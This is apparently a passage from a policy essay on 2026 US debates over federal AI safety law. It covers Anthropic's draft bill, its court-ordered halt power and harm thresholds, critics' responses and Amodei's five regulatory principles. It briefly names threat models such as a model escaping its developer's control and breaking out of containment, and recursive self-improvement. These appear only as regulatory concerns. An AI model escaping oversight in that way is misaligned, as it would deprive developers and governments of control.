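Advocates of stricter safety rules attacked the same draft for what it would let covered companies do. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main mechanism, in which outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

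The judge could do so only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had disclosed caused harm on that scale. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

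Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. His concern is understandable because the draft, as CNA reports it, bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. In June the government had used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's own frontier models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, finding the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

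Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz answers point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the power to go to court would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That claim conflicts with the ban on action by other agencies, unless an export-control order doesn't count as suspending a model. A court would probably have to settle the question, which would matter most in an emergency.

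Cimino argued that the standard for halting a model should protect against abuse of such a large power, and compared that power with urgent action over workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an advanced AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down at once and argue about it afterwards. Both have a point, and the June shutdown showed how an improvised order can harm a company and its customers. A short emergency suspension with fast court review would address much of each concern.

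Mowshowitz also complained that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. This is a strong objection to the power to halt a model but a weaker one to the draft's reporting rules, because the draft, according to Cimino, requires companies to report a model that breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. Cimino admitted that Anthropic had taken the thresholds from California's law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The draft also let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

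Anthropic soon agreed to rewrite part of the bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates had been "viscerally angry". Cimino promised clearer language on the powers states would keep, including over evaluators and a laboratory's ability to shut down its models.

Sacks objected mainly to how many companies the bill would cover, while the safety advocates objected mainly to how little it would require of them. A legislature could address much of both objections by imposing strict duties on a few very large firms, which is roughly what a high spending trigger allows. That approach would not address the open-weight models just behind those firms' models.

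### Where things stood in December 2026

The November elections changed the prospects for legislation. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

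On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of his own. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he lists five elements that a federal law should have. Together with InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a detailed Greek account, the essay describes

- risk assessments for training and internal use as well as for public release;
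- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders;
- evaluators inside the companies, with the access that employees have;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable new model may help to improve future models;
- a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safety.

These rules reach much further into a company than the October draft did. Amodei also changed the treatment of state law. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

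The waiting period suits a trigger based on the developer better than any other rule in this dispute. It targets companies that use unreleased models to speed up their own research, so a test of sales or public use would be irrelevant, and the model that matters could be one trained with relatively little compute. Such research is also expensive, so a large research budget is a sensible sign that a company can do it. Anthropic has begun a version of the rule, with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, and has postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January.

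A rule like this delays only the companies it covers. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei has said that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A wait of two to three months, repeated for each new model, could use up a substantial part of that lead. To slow Chinese developers too, Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote use of data centres from there, protect weights and algorithmic secrets, and act against distillation. The existing controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from publishing near-frontier models, and Amodei's measures would not affect weights that are already public.

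*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that the plan has no check on the officials who could stop a model, and that rules made for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents shut out new competitors. Critics on the other side include Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026). Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

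Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that Democrats could push a bill through Congress but might meet resistance from the White House. The executive branch is meanwhile considering a self-regulatory organisation, a body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under government supervision. According to Lawfare, the organisation's rules would bind all frontier AI developers with the force of law. That would require a definition of a frontier AI developer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write one based on dangerous capabilities and keep revising it.
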